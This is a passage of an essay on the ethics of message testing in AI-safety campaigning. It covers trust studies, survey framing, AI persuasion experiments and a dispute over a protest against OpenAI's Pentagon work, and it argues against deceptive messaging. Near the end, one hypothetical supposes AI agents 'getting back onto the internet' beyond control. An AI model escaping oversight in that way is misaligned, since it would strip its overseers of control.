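There is much less evidence about how this affects public trust. Blue State said that academics had not yet studied what happens to activists who burn out. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, some vaccine-hesitant people blamed official messages for their growing doubts about vaccines, but they may have been wrong about the cause.

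The trial by Batteux and colleagues shows more clearly how an ordinary message test could miss the damage. In the confident announcement, an official said a vaccine was 60% effective. In the uncertain one, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained why nobody could be more precise. The researchers expected the confident version to do better at first, but the two versions produced similar levels of trust and intention to get vaccinated. A campaign that stopped measuring then would have had no reason to prefer the uncertain version.

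The confident version lowered trust more than the uncertain one, but only after participants had read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. The uncertain announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, but it included a warning that the figure might change. This is evidence about one announcement and one correction, and nobody has measured the effects of years of tested messages from thousands of senders.

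The accumulation argument applies mainly to messages that mislead, because readers who keep finding that deadlines were fake learn to ignore deadlines. If all those groups had used tests to remove confusing sentences, people might well trust them more.

Even when messages are accurate, testing can make their tone less informative. If every group has picked its tone from test results, you can learn from an urgent message what works on people like you, but much less about how serious the sender thinks the danger is. A campaigner can partly fix this by stating plainly how likely she thinks the danger is.

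### No wording is neutral

Campaigners, like surgeons, have to frame the facts somehow, and even the more careful of the two petition wordings frames them. Its 5% figure comes from a survey that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to answer after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

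Summarising a set of answers also requires a choice. Before reading any argument, the Americans in the AI Impacts polls put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 24% on average, but the median was 11%. A campaigner could truthfully report either figure.

Some framings mislead people more than others. A writer could say that half of the respondents answered 11% or less and that some much higher answers pulled the average up to 24%. This is still a framing, but a reader who later sees the full results won't feel cheated.

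### Listening to an audience

A better defence of testing is that ignoring an audience is also disrespectful. Someone who writes only to satisfy herself treats her readers' worries as unimportant. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people who worried about AI and jobs often talked about respect and being replaceable. A campaigner who had assumed they cared only about wages would have learned that they had other concerns.

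A campaigner who tests her messages may use the results to change her proposals or only her words. In Engagious' second round, some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaigner could answer her by adding independent audits to the proposal or by admitting that enforcement is a weakness. She could also find a wording that stops people from thinking about enforcement. The same focus group could prompt any of these responses, but only the first two treat the woman's question as a reason. Jacobs and Shapiro found politicians doing the third when they used polls to reshape their arguments but not their policies.

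Some of the case for testing also rests on a low opinion of the public. Trippenbach and colleagues quote with approval the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that "lots of people don't really have world models", and they call people "emotional decision-makers". In a footnote, they tell readers in AI safety that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but that most people are different. They may be right, but the charge of disrespect is most justified here, because they would give their colleagues the argument but choose what to tell everyone else by its effect.

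Alexander objects that people who write that facts don't work on the public support this claim with facts and expect their own readers to be convinced. He thinks that "the same kind of logic that convinced you can convince them", though it may take years.

Some evidence supports him. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight strategies for changing people's political opinions, including storytelling and moral appeals. The most persuasive strategy, concentrating on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. In a separate check on conversations with GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

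These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, the participants had signed up for a paid study, and some of the facts were false. In the later study with petitions, presenting facts produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, so people may respond to evidence and still not act on it. A campaigner whose supporters agree but do nothing could send them a reminder or a link to the petition, neither of which requires her to think badly of their reasoning.

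### The appeal to high stakes

Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone could accept every criticism so far and reply that the danger justifies some manipulation. Suppose that a misleading advertisement would raise the chance of a safety law by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the law would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

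8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 80,000.

Set against 80,000 lives, misleading some newspaper readers seems a small wrong.

The trouble is that the same sum would also justify forging documents or bribing a minister. It also depends on guesses that can easily reverse it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that journalists expose the advertisement, and that exposure would lower the law's chances by 0.4 points. The expected change in the law's chances is then

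(0.75 × 0.1) − (0.25 × 0.4) = −0.025 points,

and the advertisement costs 20,000 lives in expectation. Nobody knows these numbers to anything like the necessary precision, and the person estimating them has already written the advertisement and wants to use it.

An AI company that expects its products to cure cancer could similarly decide that the benefits justify misleading people about the risks, and the public would then have no reason to believe either side.

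*An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, a forum post about a protest against OpenAI ("EA" means effective altruist), argues that people who calculate that a deception would do good on balance should ignore the calculation. It blames that kind of reasoning for the collapse of FTX. The protest's organiser denied that she had meant to deceive anyone.

An absolute ban on manipulation is hard to defend, because almost nobody would apply it to an interrogator looking for a hidden bomb. But a campaign lasts for years, so its organisers have time to look for an honest message that works nearly as well. They also have an unusually strong reason to protect their credibility, because they will need people to believe them at once if an AI system ever gets out of control.

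### Whether support survives the details

The dispute about the protest also produced a useful rule. The organiser announced a demonstration in February 2024 under the slogan "Stop working with the Pentagon!" and explained that OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and was taking on the Pentagon as a client. The organiser didn't mention in the announcement that the known work consisted of cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, or that the policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop weapons.

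According to the post, several people came because they thought OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI, and a housemate of the author lost interest after hearing the details. The author concludes that organisers should want people to become more likely to attend as they learn more.

The organiser replied that she opposed any work with the military, partly because cybersecurity could be a first step towards weapons. She hadn't expected people to assume that the work already involved weapons. Her proofreaders knew the subject as well as she did and hadn't noticed the problem. The author says he had warned her about it, and she says she found his criticisms confusing.

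None of this resulted from message testing, and a little testing might have prevented it. She could have shown the announcement to ten strangers, for example, and asked what they thought OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. Someone who avoids testing out of respect for her audience can still mislead them badly.

The author's rule is too strict as a general test of honesty. Almost every good policy has costs, and some people will stop supporting it when they hear about them. In the experiments by Petersen and colleagues, telling people openly about a vaccine's bad features made them less willing to have it. An honest reminder to get a flu shot would therefore break the rule if learning that the shot can cause a sore arm put a few people off.

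The rule is also too lenient, because a lie can pass it. Suppose a leaflet falsely says that OpenAI's agents wiped the public datasets on Hugging Face. Readers later learn that the datasets were untouched, but also that OpenAI took 11 days to raise the alarm after its agents got back onto the internet. Their support for incident-reporting rules might well increase, even though the leaflet's claim was a lie.

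A more modest test is whether most of the people a message wins over would stay persuaded after learning the relevant facts the campaigner knowingly left out. If 100 people sign the petition after reading "Experts warn AI could wipe out humanity", she could show them the researchers' median estimate and ask whether they still want to sign. If 90 do, the omission made little difference, but if only 40 do, most of the signatures depended on it. Some people change their minds just because they are asked twice, so she would also need to ask other signers the same question after giving them irrelevant information instead.

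On this version, the "reserved for you" text would probably pass, because few patients would cancel a flu shot if they learned that nobody had put a dose aside. A petition about chatbots and children is harder to predict. Nobody seems to have asked parents how much, if at all, they would mind that its organisers also fear extinction.

Someone must still decide which facts are relevant, and an opponent will suggest only those that lower support. The organiser of the protest could fairly insist that people also hear her argument that cybersecurity leads to weapons. An announcement with both the details and her argument would have been longer and might have drawn a smaller crowd, though perhaps not much smaller. The day after the protest, the post's author spoke to three participants who hadn't known what the Pentagon work was, and all three would gladly have come to a protest about OpenAI's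 recklessness in general.
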